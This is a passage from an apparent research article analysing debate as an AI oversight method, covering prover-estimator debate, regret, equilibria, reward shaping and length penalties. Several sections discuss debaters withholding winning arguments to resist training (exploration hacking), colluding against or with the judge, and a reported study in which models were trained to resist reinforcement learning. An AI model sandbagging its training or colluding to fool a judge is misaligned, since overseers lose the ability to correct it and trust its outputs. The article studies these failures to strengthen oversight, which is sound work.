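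4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The prover earns a reward if these imply a different probability for the original claim and it named the direction of the error correctly. It loses if it named the wrong direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats. After d levels, human judgment settles the last claim.

The estimator always receives the negative of the prover's reward, so the game is zero-sum. When an obfuscated argument has one false subclaim among q, the estimator can give each subclaim a 1/q probability of being false. If the prover can do no better than guess which one is false, it will usually pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 1/q, and so receive little reward.

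The guarantee for honest provers requires arguments to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a small probability p of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρp. The paper's example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Reversing this conclusion requires overturning a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. A long mathematical proof may be far less stable, since one false step can invalidate it. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier preprint, which mistakenly defined stability using conditional rather than marginal probabilities.

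The reward in step 2 has weight R = 1/ρ^(d+1), and the main theorem uses R to bound the prover's payoff in two ways. First, a prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument can guarantee an expected payoff of at least R against any estimator, however powerful. Second, for every prover strategy there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that limits the prover's expected payoff to R times its probability of answering correctly, plus a small error η. The second bound doesn't require stability, so unstable arguments make the protocol less useful but don't help a dishonest prover.

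The rewards can be small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, R is 1/256. The paper's theorem guarantees that the prover is right at least 95% of the time only if each player is within about 0.00004 of its best response. If average regret falls as 1/√T, reaching that threshold takes hundreds of millions of debates, before accounting for the number of strategies.

### From single strategies to mixtures

The paper's equilibrium theorem covers Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover commits to a single strategy. Low-regret training yields mixtures of strategies, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them.

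The checking game shows why. If debater A must commit to a single action, it gets 0 for honesty, because B will pass, and −1 for lying, because B will check. A therefore commits to honesty, and the Stackelberg equilibrium in single strategies is entirely honest, whereas in every CCE of the same game A lies in a third of debates.

For prover-estimator debate, one missing step separates the two cases. Let δ be the paper's error tolerance, and suppose that η = δR and that training reaches a CCE in which neither player can gain more than δR by deviating. An honest prover can guarantee about (1 − 2δ)R, allowing for questions where its argument fails, so the value of the game is at least that. By the collapse theorem, the prover's average strategy guarantees at least (1 − 4δ)R. The missing step is to show that some permitted estimator can limit this mixture's payoff to R times its probability of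 being correct, plus δR. That probability would then have to be at least 1 − 5δ, the same figure the paper proves for single strategies.

The paper does not establish that such an estimator exists. Its proof fixes one prover and builds the estimator from calls to that prover, which reveal, among other things, which subclaim it would pick next. An estimator facing a mixture of provers cannot tell which one to call. Suppose each prover in a very large mixture has its own pair of secret primes and makes claims about their product. Each prover could tell which of its claims are false and collect rewards for errors that an estimator, unable to identify the prover, has no efficient way to avoid. This doesn't prove that false final answers would increase a prover's reward, but the argument against that possibility no longer applies.

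The difficulty is smaller if the mixture consists of a few saved versions of one model. An estimator could run all of them and weight each by how well it fits the transcript so far, which in effect treats the mixture as a single randomizing prover. The paper's argument should then apply, though the computation needed grows with the number of versions.

### Debaters that forgo reward

All of these results assume that debaters take available rewards. A model might decline them if it expects training to change its goals, or if it values something outside the debate. It could avoid making arguments that would win so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking.

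In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat this as a major gap in the case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a somewhat superhuman research agent inside an AI company. They argue that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, that the agent is mostly correct in any such equilibrium, that continued training keeps it mostly correct after deployment, and that a few errors could not cause a disaster.

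Low regret is relevant to the first of these claims. Training may settle at a local equilibrium, where small changes to a model's policy don't help but a very different policy would. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main reason this might happen, but they call this mostly a hunch and leave the space for supporting evidence blank. They ask developers to obtain exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not missing high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. Such a guarantee is an upper bound on regret, which is how much better another policy could do.

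Ordinary reward curves can't show whether debaters are arguing as well as they can. Suppose both debaters withhold a decisive objection in 20% of debates, and a debater who raised its objection would increase its chance of winning those debates from 50% to 90%. Each debater has a regret of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, but both still win half their debates, as they would if both argued as well as they could. In a constant-sum game the average of the two rewards never changes, so it carries no information about effort.

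A commenter raised the possibility that debaters could collude against the judge. Marie_DB, a co-author of the sketch, replied that exploration guarantees are meant to address this. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw could get more reward by pointing it out, so if developers can verify that trying further strategies would not significantly increase a debater's reward, they have some evidence against such collusion. She added that nobody yet knows whether any of the proposed guarantees will work.

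This reply fits the theorem well because it makes collusion measurable as missed reward. It does not cover the matched play of the three-line game, where no fixed policy would earn more. It also does not cover a judge that joins the collusion, because the judge's verdicts then no longer reward the better argument. Marie_DB acknowledged that the sketch barely addresses this case and suggested that a less capable judge might be unable to manipulate its own training.

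Buhl and colleagues list several possible sources of exploration guarantees. Developers could train a separate model to predict the returns to further exploration. They could also sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate what a debater should be able to find. Other proposals use the network's internal structure to look for training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward.

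### Retraining one debater against the other

The most direct proposal is to hold one debater, Alice, fixed and keep training the other, Bob, against her. Buhl and colleagues suggest that if Alice's reward does not fall significantly, this is evidence that she was not exploration hacking. In the answer game, both debaters get zero if both always lie. If Bob switches to the truth after further training, he gets m and Alice's reward falls to −m, which reveals the problem.

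We also need a second test that retrains Alice against a fixed Bob. In the checking game, suppose Alice takes A's role and always lies, while Bob takes B's role and always checks. Alice already gets −1, the lowest possible payoff, so retraining Bob can't reduce it. She passes the first test even though she could raise her payoff from −1 to 1 by being honest. The second test would reveal this.

| Play in the checking game | Alice's payoff | Gain from retraining Bob | Gain from retraining Alice |
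|---|---|---|---|
| Alice always lies, Bob always checks | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alice always lies, Bob always passes | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both use minimax strategies | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

If both searches find the best policy, the two gains add up to the exploitability gap. The two tests measure how exploitable the models are now when applied to the current models, and the regret that the theorem uses when applied to stored opponents from all of training.

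A real search may fall short, and exploration hacking could itself cause this. If the retrained Bob starts from the old Bob's weights, he may keep avoiding the same arguments. Common reinforcement learning methods learn only from what a model produces, so they cannot reinforce the decisive objection if a debater never produces it. GRPO, for example, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

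*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can resist training in this way. The researchers fine-tuned models to underperform on biosecurity or AI research tasks using specific strategies, then tried to recover the hidden ability with reinforcement learning. The models resisted while still performing well on related tasks. The researchers also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing exploration when they have enough information about their training.

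The researchers in this study trained the models to resist, and the models did not debate. The experiment therefore shows that resistance is possible, not that debate training would produce it. It also suggests a way to strengthen the retraining test. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples of the task quickly restored the suppressed abilities, so developers could train Bob to imitate good criticism before letting him compete. This would work best where people can write or recognize good criticism, but that is harder on the questions that debate is meant for.

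### Averages that converge while policies cycle

Low regret limits how exploitable average play is over training. But developers usually deploy the latest model, and its policy can be far from the average. In the nine-round cycle described for the checking game, both debaters had zero regret and their average play was minimax, but in two of the nine rounds A lied and B did not check. A developer who stopped training in one of those rounds would have a debater that lies and an opponent that doesn't check.

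*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) reports similar behaviour for Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching. A player using this method switches to another action with a probability proportional to how much it regrets not having made that switch before. If all players use it, their average joint play converges to the set of correlated equilibria. The overview simulates the method in matching pennies, a game in which each player picks heads or tails and one player wins if the picks match. Even when averaged over 200-round windows, play spent long intervals away from equilibrium.

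The theorem supports deploying the mixture of saved versions. A developer who wants to deploy a single version has to test it, for example by retraining an opponent against it. Playing the latest debater against opponents from earlier in training would also help. If it loses to old opponents that its recent predecessors could beat, it has probably forgotten something, as in the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared.

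### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*, which they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY reading-comprehension dataset. The prover and estimator started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for human judgment, checking each final subclaim several times and taking a majority vote.

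Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each claim in a batch. The estimator trained after every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct label of 0 or 1. The prover trained only every fifth iteration, so it had at most 20 rounds of updates. Its training used GRPO with a KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the original model. This schedule follows the protocol paper, which recommends updating the estimator more often so that the prover faces an opponent that has already adapted to it.

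Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The 8-billion-parameter run needed 200 GB of GPU memory and took four days to complete 120 iterations.

A judge would learn almost nothing from a debate like the sample from the 3-billion-parameter run. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

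In Guan and Hou's main run, the KL divergence between the prover and its starting model remained almost flat, so the prover had hardly changed. They note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Guan and Hou describe the outcome as a collapse into uninformative equilibria and attribute it to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, but their measurements support the simpler reading that the models barely changed. Such models have not reached an equilibrium and are not cycling around one.

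The experiment also departed from the zero-sum game. The estimator was rewarded for the accuracy of its probabilities instead of receiving the negative of the prover's reward, and the prover had the additional KL penalty. The collapse theorem would therefore not have applied even if both models had learned well. The debates were shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the study did not test the protocol's main purpose.

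The study does show that low regret is far from automatic. The authors propose checking that the judge's labels are consistent, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, before training the two together. They would also restrict subclaims to a few fixed types, such as quoting a passage or identifying a contradiction. These steps would make it easier to tell whether a later failure came from the incentives or from models that could not yet play the game.

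## Which reward terms leave the result intact

Debate training often rewards a debater for more than the verdict. A developer may add penalties, bonuses or rewards for progress, so that the first debater receives v + s₁ and the second −v + s₂. The shaping terms s₁ and s₂ may each depend on both debaters' strategies. The verdict payoffs cancel, so the total reward is s₁ + s₂. If this total varies, the game is not constant-sum and the proof of the collapse theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem's conclusion often still holds, because many such games give the players the same incentives as some zero-sum game.

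### Payments a debater cannot influence

Suppose the first debater receives an extra reward h(b) that depends only on the second debater's strategy b. Under a joint distribution μ, this adds E_μ[h(b)] to the first debater's expected reward whether it follows μ or deviates to any fixed policy, so its gain from deviating does not change. Every ε-CCE of the original game is therefore an ε-CCE of the new one, and neither debater's regret changes.

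Now suppose the total shaping is separable, meaning that s₁ + s₂ = f(a) + g(b) for some functions f and g.

1. Subtract g(b) from the first debater's reward. This changes none of its incentives, because it does not control b.
2. Subtract f(a) from the second debater's reward, which changes none of its incentives either.
3. The two rewards now add up to s₁ + s₂ − f(a) − g(b) = 0.

The shaped game therefore has the same ε-CCEs as a zero-sum game in which the first debater receives w(a,b) = v(a,b) + s₁(a,b) − g(b). By the collapse theorem, the marginals of every CCE are minimax strategies for w, but not necessarily for v.

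The simplest case is a penalty on each debater for its own effort. In *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) study contests in which players spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. They turn a two-player contest into a zero-sum game by replacing each player's effort penalty with the difference between its own penalty and its opponent's.

Only the sum of the two debaters' shaping terms has to split into a function of one debater's strategy plus a function of the other's. A transfer of reward from one debater to the other cancels from this sum, even if the amount depends on both strategies in a complicated way.

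With separable terms, both debaters can prefer a different outcome. Suppose searching for more evidence reduces a debater's reward by 0.05. Searching raises its chance of winning by 0.1 if its opponent does not search, but neither gains an advantage if both search. Each cell gives the first debater's reward, then the second's.

| | Skip | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0, 0 | −0.1, 0.05 |
| Search | 0.05, −0.1 | −0.05, −0.05 |

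Both debaters would do better if neither searched, but low-regret debaters cannot sustain this. Whatever its opponent does, a debater gets 0.05 more from searching than from skipping, so each skipped search adds 0.05 to its total regret. A debater with an average regret of at most 0.01 can therefore skip at most 20% of the time. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, which Hwang and Rey-Bellet give as an example of a game equivalent to a zero-sum one.

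There is an exception when a debater is exactly indifferent between searching and skipping. If the penalty for a search is 0.1 and equals the gain from searching, every combination of searching and skipping is a CCE. Both debaters can then skip, and each avoids the 0.1 penalty without any regret. This can't happen in an ordinary zero-sum game, where all CCEs give a player the same reward. Exact ties are unusual. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that two-player games of this class with finitely many strategies typically have a single Nash equilibrium.

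### Testing for separability

Let s = s₁ + s₂ be the total shaping. Take any two policies for each debater, a and a′ for the first and b and b′ for the second, and compute the crossed difference

s(a,b) − s(a′,b) − s(a,b′) + s(a′,b′).

If s is separable, everything cancels and the result is zero. Conversely, suppose every crossed difference is zero. Fix one policy for each debater, a₀ and b₀. Then

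s(a,b) = s(a,b₀) + s(a₀,b) − s(a₀,b₀),

which is a function of a plus a function of b. The total is therefore separable exactly when all crossed differences vanish.

Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, use this reconstruction to test whole payoff tables. Their algorithm rebuilds a table from one row and one column and compares the result with the original. Its running time is proportional to the number of cells, and on a desktop computer the algorithm recognized games with 10,000 actions per player in 3.6 seconds on average.

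The full table for a language model debate is too large to write out, but a developer can sample from it. Two saved versions of each debater give four pairings, and the developer only has to record the total reward in each. The judge's verdict cancels out of the total, so a noisy judge does not make the test harder. A single crossed difference that is clearly not zero shows that the total is not separable. Finding only zeros is weaker evidence that it is separable, because the sample may have missed the policies that interact.

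The test is useful partly because charges that look separable may not be. What a policy does in a given debate can depend on what the opponent says. Suppose the second debater pays 0.5 for each check. One of its policies always checks, and another checks only when the first debater cites a statistic. The charges are:

| | Always check | Check only statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Cite a statistic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
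| Cite none | 0.5 | 0 |

The crossed difference of the total shaping is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The penalty applies only to the second debater's behaviour, but the first debater can influence how often it applies. A penalty on a debater's own actions is guaranteed to be separable only if the opponent cannot affect those actions, as when both debaters choose simultaneously.

### Unequal weights and strategically zero-sum games

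The two debaters' rewards can be on different scales. Multiplying all of one debater's rewards by a positive constant multiplies its regret by the same constant and does not change its preferences between strategies. So the collapse also holds if u₂ + γu₁ is separable for some positive γ, even when u₁ + u₂ is not.

Heyman and Gupta demonstrate this with rock-paper-scissors. They double the row player's payoffs, quadruple the column player's, and add amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. The sum of the two payoffs then ranges from 0 to 19 and fails the crossed-difference test. The weighted sum with γ = 2 passes the test, and the only Nash equilibrium is still for both players to play each action a third of the time.

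Unequal weights can also make a harmless shaping term harmful. Suppose the first debater receives 2v + h(a,b) and the second receives −v − h(a,b). The transfer h cancels in the unweighted sum, but v remains. Halving the first debater's reward removes v but leaves −h/2. Unless h is separable or varies in step with v, no choice of γ removes both terms.

Moulin and Vial named this class of games "strategically zero-sum". They showed that these are exactly the games that have no completely mixed equilibrium that correlated play can improve on, for a wide range of ways to correlate. An equilibrium is completely mixed if each player uses every one of their actions with positive probability.

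Heyman and Gupta formally define two games as strategically equivalent if they have the same Nash equilibria, which is too weak a condition for the collapse theorem. The game from Moulin and Vial with payoffs of 3, 7 and 2 on its diagonal has a single Nash equilibrium, Top and Left, and so does a zero-sum game in which Top and Left are dominant actions. However, both players can gain by correlating their play only in the Moulin and Vial game. Heyman and Gupta's algorithm looks for a stronger relation, in which each player's payoffs are rescaled by a positive factor and shifted by terms that player cannot influence. This relation preserves every exact CCE. Games related to a zero-sum game in this way also share two of its other properties: any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, and fictitious play, in which each player best responds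 to the other's past frequencies, converges.

Strictly competitive games are a smaller class than strategically zero-sum games. In a strictly competitive game, the two players rank all outcomes in opposite orders, and they do the same for all pairs of mixed strategies. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves in very general form that such games are zero-sum up to a change of scale and a constant. The search game is not strictly competitive, since both debaters prefer skipping together to searching together, but it is still strategically zero-sum. So a developer who wants the collapse doesn't have to make the debaters disagree about every outcome.

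### Rewards for progress during a debate

A verdict comes only at the end of a debate, so it gives a debater little information about which of its statements helped. Potential-based shaping adds feedback along the way. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s of the debate, and a move from s to s′ earns

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. Over a debate that runs from s₀ to s_T, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If every final state has zero potential, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on the question but not on anything the debaters do.

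For example, a developer could use a provisional judge's estimate of the first debater's chance of winning as the potential. Suppose there is no discounting, and the estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 and falls to 0.4 before the verdict. The debater gains 0.2, then loses 0.3, then loses the remaining 0.4 when the debate ends and the potential drops to zero. The total is −0.5, as it would be for any other sequence of estimates starting at 0.5.

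Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form does not change which policies are optimal for a single learner. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to Nash equilibria in 2011, as *ARMS* (2026) recounts. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) independently proved the same extension in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. They also proved a converse, that a shaping term that depends on states but lacks this form may change the equilibria of some game. In debate, the guarantee also covers CCEs and regret, because the shaping adds the same constant to every strategy's payoff.

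The result depends on the final shaping term, which is easy to leave out. Without the loss of 0.4 in the example, the debater would keep a reward for impressing the provisional judge. If the other debater received the opposite amount, the game would still be zero-sum, but with a different payoff. If both debaters were instead rewarded using a potential for the transcript's clarity, leaving out the final term would give them a shared reward that depends on both strategies.

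The discount factors used for shaping and learning also have to match. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of its experiments, and reported that the practical effect was negligible in its setting. The mismatch leaves an extra reward equal to 5% of each intermediate state's discounted potential. In a six-step debate with potentials between 0 and 1, these rewards can total as much as 0.23, which is larger than many plausible honesty margins.

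Even when the guarantee holds, it covers equilibria and not the path of training. *SAT-MARL* notes that potential-based shaping can help or hurt performance, depending on the task and the potential. Lu and colleagues cite Wiewiora's finding that, in Q-learning, such shaping has the same effect as choosing particular starting estimates. A potential can therefore speed up learning if it makes those estimates more accurate, or slow it down if it introduces errors that training has to correct.

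### More lying without collusion

Potential-based shaping preserves the equilibrium. A separable term can move the equilibrium while preserving the collapse, and the debaters may be less honest at the new equilibrium.

In the checking game, where A argues honestly or lies and B checks or passes, suppose B loses 0.5 reward for each check. A and B choose simultaneously, so the penalty depends only on B's action and is separable. If A is honest with probability p, B expects −p + (1 − p) − 0.5 = 0.5 − 2p from checking and −(1 − p) from passing. These are equal at p = 1/2. A's payoffs have not changed, so B must still check a third of the time to make A indifferent.

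The probability that A is honest therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the probability that A lies and B passes rises from 2/9 to 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. These are the only values possible in a CCE, because the equivalent zero-sum game, like the original, has only one CCE.

| Charge for each check | A is honest | B checks | A lies and B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (a bonus) | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
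| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

Penalising B for checking changes only A's behaviour. B checks only if A lies often enough to make checking worthwhile, so A's rate of lying rises to that point. If the penalty exceeds 2, however, B never checks and A always lies.

A's expected reward stays at 1/3 and B's falls from −1/3 to −1/2, so neither gains. The debaters are not colluding, and a developer who looked only for signs of cooperation would find none. The table also shows that a separable term can improve honesty, since a bonus of 0.5 for checking halves the rate of unchecked lies. But a bonus that is too large would make B check every argument, even when there was no reason for suspicion.

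### When matching starts to pay

In the three-line game of precedent, statistics and mechanism, debaters with zero-sum rewards gained nothing by always choosing the same line. Suppose a developer subtracts c from both debaters' rewards whenever their lines differ, perhaps because the judge finds such debates harder to follow.

The total shaping is zero when the lines match and −2c when they differ. For the first two lines, the crossed difference is 0 + 2c + 2c + 0 = 4c, so the total is not separable. Rescaling one debater's rewards does not make it separable, because the verdict payoffs contribute nothing to this crossed difference and the two penalties add up rather than cancel under any positive weight.

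If the debaters always choose the same line and use each line equally often, neither incurs the charge and each averages zero. A debater that commits to one line still averages zero on the verdict, but its line differs from its opponent's two thirds of the time, so its expected reward is −2c/3. For any c above zero, matched play is therefore better than committing to any one line.

Each debater's average regret is then −2c/3, and the two regrets sum to −4c/3. As with constant-sum rewards, a negative sum is impossible under separable shaping. (If the debaters' rewards have different weights, the regrets need the same rescaling before they are added.) More generally, each debater's best fixed policy earns at least as much as its average strategy would earn against an independent opponent with the same frequencies. It follows that

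sum of regrets ≥ total shaping under independent play − total shaping under actual play.

If the left side is negative, the debaters collect more total reward by correlating their choices than they would by choosing independently at the same rates. The converse does not hold. The debaters can gain from correlation even when their regrets sum to a positive number, because poor play adds regret that can outweigh the gain.

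Hwang and Rey-Bellet's decomposition isolates the part of the reward that makes this possible. They prove that every game splits in exactly one way into a game equivalent to a zero-sum one and a common-interest game in which each row and column averages zero. In a two-player game, the common-interest part is half the total shaping with its row and column averages removed, so it is zero when the total is separable. In the three-line game, it gives each debater 2c/3 when the lines match and −c/3 when they differ.

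The charge also allows coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) whose marginals are not minimax strategies for the verdict. For example, with c = 0.1, both debaters can argue from precedent 40% of the time, from mechanism 33% and from statistics 27%. They average zero, and neither could earn more by always using one line of argument, so this is an exact CCE. However, an opponent that always argued from statistics would win 40% of debates against this mixture and lose 33%.

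Correlated equilibria are less fragile than coarse correlated equilibria. A debater told to argue from precedent could still switch to statistics and gain 1 − c, so matched play is not a correlated equilibrium unless c is at least 1. Viossat (2009), in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, proves that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, every game with sufficiently similar payoffs also has only one, and the two equilibria use the same actions. The three-line game has a single correlated equilibrium, so a small enough charge cannot create a matched one. In *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria*, Viossat identifies a class of games in which the marginals of every correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. This class is wider than the two-player zero-sum games and includes every two-player game with a unique correlated equilibrium. Low swap regret would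 therefore protect against a small shared charge where low external regret does not, but it is much harder to achieve.

### Whether learners find the joint gain

Training may never reach a profitable arrangement, even if one exists. In *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) study a family of algorithms in which a learner shifts gradually towards strategies that have done well and treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. They prove that if both players in a two-player game use such an algorithm for long enough, with a small enough learning rate, either play comes close to a Nash equilibrium in some round or the average play is a strong CCE. In a strong CCE, every fixed deviation makes the deviating player worse off by at least some positive amount. In the second case, each player's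 total regret becomes negative and keeps falling in proportion to the number of rounds.

Matched play in the charged three-line game is a strong coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In zero-sum games, the two players' regrets cannot both be negative, so these learners must approach a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues note that the same argument applies to strategically zero-sum games.

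A game with three actions per player illustrates the alternative. Its only Nash equilibrium gives the two players a combined payoff of 0.58. After 1,000 rounds, two learners playing the game had averaged a combined 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. One had averaged 0.48 and the other 0.50, while the best fixed action would have earned them 0.33 and 0.34. Both regrets were negative after about 60 rounds. The learners had no communication channel, and each optimized only its own payoff. They moved away from the Nash equilibrium even when they started near it.

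By contrast, in versions of two other benchmark games, Sheriff and Battleship, the same kind of learner approached a Nash equilibrium even though the games are not constant-sum. Unlike debaters, these learners also get feedback on every strategy. The results are good evidence that simple, selfish learning can find a joint gain, but they do not show how often language models would find one.

### How much harm a small term can do

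A small reward term can do only limited harm, even if it fails the crossed-difference test. Suppose each shaping term's highest and lowest values differ by at most r, and let μ be an ε-CCE of the shaped game.

1. The first debater gains at most ε in total reward by committing to a policy a′.
2. The switch can reduce its shaping reward by at most r, so its verdict payoff can rise by at most ε + r.
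3. The same holds for the second debater, so μ is an (ε + r)-CCE of the unshaped verdict game.
4. By the collapse theorem, the exploitability gap of the average strategies under the verdict payoff is at most 2ε + 2r.

This is MacQueen's approximate result with the shaping counted as additional error. r needs to cover only how much a debater can change its own shaping term while its opponent's policy stays fixed. In the three-line example with c = 0.1, r is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2, while the uneven matched play has a gap of 0.14.

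For the answer game, the same substitution changes the earlier limit on false answers from ε/m to (ε + r)/m. With a margin m of 0.2 and ε = 0.01, false answers average at most 5% without shaping and at most 30% with a term that varies by r = 0.05. Once r reaches m, the bound no longer limits the rate of false answers.

If each debater has only two strategies, a true answer and a false one, 30% is too pessimistic. The truth earns at least 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 more than a falsehood whatever the opponent does, so regret of 0.01 limits false answers to about 6.7%. With more strategies, the same regret allows a rate close to 30%. Suppose each debater opens with one of 100 stock phrases before seeing the other's choice, and both earn 0.05 if the phrases match. The debaters can then match every time, use all the phrases equally often, and both give false answers in 29% of debates.

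A debater that switched to always telling the truth with one fixed phrase would gain 0.2 × 0.29 = 0.058 from the verdict. But it would match only 1% of the time and lose 0.0495 of its bonus. Its net gain would be less than 0.01, so the arrangement is a 0.01-CCE. The bonus for matching is the same whether the answers are true or false. It allows false answers to persist because a debater that leaves the arrangement loses bonus.

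A developer can therefore compare the size of a shaping term with the honesty margin before training. A bonus of 0.02 is minor if the honest side wins 70% of debates, a margin of 0.2, but could remove all protection if the honest side wins only 52%, a margin of 0.02. The margin may be smallest on the hardest questions, where developers most need debate to work.

### Paying each debater the difference

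A developer can make any game with side terms zero-sum again by subtracting each debater's side term from the other's reward. With side terms t₁ and t₂ added to the verdict v, the first debater receives v + t₁ − t₂ and the second −v + t₂ − t₁. These rewards sum to zero in every debate, whatever the terms depend on, so the collapse theorem applies in full to the payoff v + t₁ − t₂.

If each term depends only on its own debater's strategy, this repair does not change any incentive, because a debater cannot influence the amount the repair adds to or subtracts from its reward. The shaped game was therefore already equivalent to a zero-sum game. The repair is still convenient because a developer can detect mistakes by checking that the rewards in the training logs sum to zero.

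It cannot undo a shift in the equilibrium. In the checking game, A would now receive 0.5 whenever B checked, but A would still be honest only half the time, and a third of debates would still contain an unchecked lie. The worst-case bound on exploitability under the verdict payoff also stays at 2ε + 2r.

When a term depends on both strategies, subtracting the opponent's term from each debater's reward changes the debaters' incentives, because each now gains when its opponent incurs a charge. If B decides whether to check after reading A's argument, A has a reason to make sound arguments look suspicious so that B is charged for needless checks. Without this subtraction, B's charge would not directly affect A's reward.

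Subtracting the opponent's reward term from each debater's own cancels any term they share. In the three-line game, both debaters always receive the same penalty, so the difference is always zero. The subtraction removes the reward for matching, but it also removes whatever the developer hoped to achieve with the penalty. No zero-sum reward can give both debaters a reason to want the same outcome, so a developer who wants them to cooperate on a side goal has to either accept that they have a common interest or pursue the goal outside their rewards.

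## Length penalties

Developers limit how much debaters say for two reasons: judges often prefer long speeches, and every token costs money.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) defines verbosity bias as a tendency to favour longer responses even when the extra content adds nothing, and notes that both human and language model judges show it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that debaters' ratings rose significantly with the length of their arguments. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions and found that three of five judge models preferred the longer one, GPT-4o was roughly neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter. A model can learn during training to exploit a judge that rewards length. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025),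 a model trained without a length penalty produced answers that quickly grew longer, while the reasoning behind them stayed about the same length.

Debate also uses many tokens because each debater re-reads the whole transcript every round. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that debates used 2.3 to 4.1 times as many tokens as a control that generated about the same amount of text. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) measured 59,500 tokens for a five-round debate between three models on school math problems.

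A developer can respond in four ways:

1. Charge each debater for its own words.
2. Charge both debaters for the whole transcript.
3. Charge a debater only for words above a limit (a soft penalty).
4. Cut speeches off at a limit, so that the judge never sees the rest.

### One simultaneous speech

Suppose each debater gives a single speech without seeing the other's, and receives a penalty of k for each word it uses. As in the search game, each penalty depends only on that debater's own strategy, so the total penalty is separable and the collapse theorem still applies.

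A per-word penalty can still change the equilibrium. If 100 words of padding raise a debater's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, a penalty of 0.0003 per word cancels the advantage. It also discourages 100 words of sound argument that would raise the chance of winning by less than 3 points.

Penalizing both debaters for the length of the whole transcript is separable here too, because each debater's extra penalty depends only on the other's speech. A penalty that starts when the two speeches together pass 300 words is not separable, because whether one speech triggers it depends on the length of the other.

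Borrowing a length penalty from ordinary training could make the total shaping non-separable even in this simple case. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common form that gives a reward of 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with γ small enough that length does not dominate the reward. Debate has no answer key, so a natural adaptation would penalize only the winner. Suppose γ is 0.001, speeches are 100 or 200 words long, and a long speech beats a short one 60% of the time. The winner's average penalty is 0.1 if both speeches are short, 0.2 if both are long and 0.16 if they differ. The crossed difference of the total shaping is −0.1 − 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.02, so the total is not separable. Penalizing both debaters regardless of the verdict brings the crossed difference back to zero.

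### Debates with replies

Once debaters can reply, a penalty on a debater's own words also depends on its opponent, because A may need to say more if B contests its opening. For example, suppose A opens with 50 words and B answers with 50. One of A's policies adds a 100-word defence if B contests the opening, and the other never adds anything. The table gives the number of words A says.

| | B contests | B agrees |
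|---|---|---|
| A defends if contested | 150 | 50 |
| A never defends | 50 | 50 |

B's length is the same in all four cells, so it cancels out of the crossed difference. The crossed difference of A's word counts is 150 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 100, so with a penalty of 0.001 per word, the crossed difference of the total shaping is −0.1.

The general argument has the same structure:

1. Let L(a,b) be the cost A incurs with policy a against policy b.
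2. Pick two policies b and b′ for B that cost B the same fixed amount but say different things.
3. Pick a policy a′ for A whose cost is also fixed, whatever B says.
4. In the crossed difference, B's costs cancel and so do the two terms for a′. What remains is L(a,b) − L(a,b′), the change in A's cost when B says something different.

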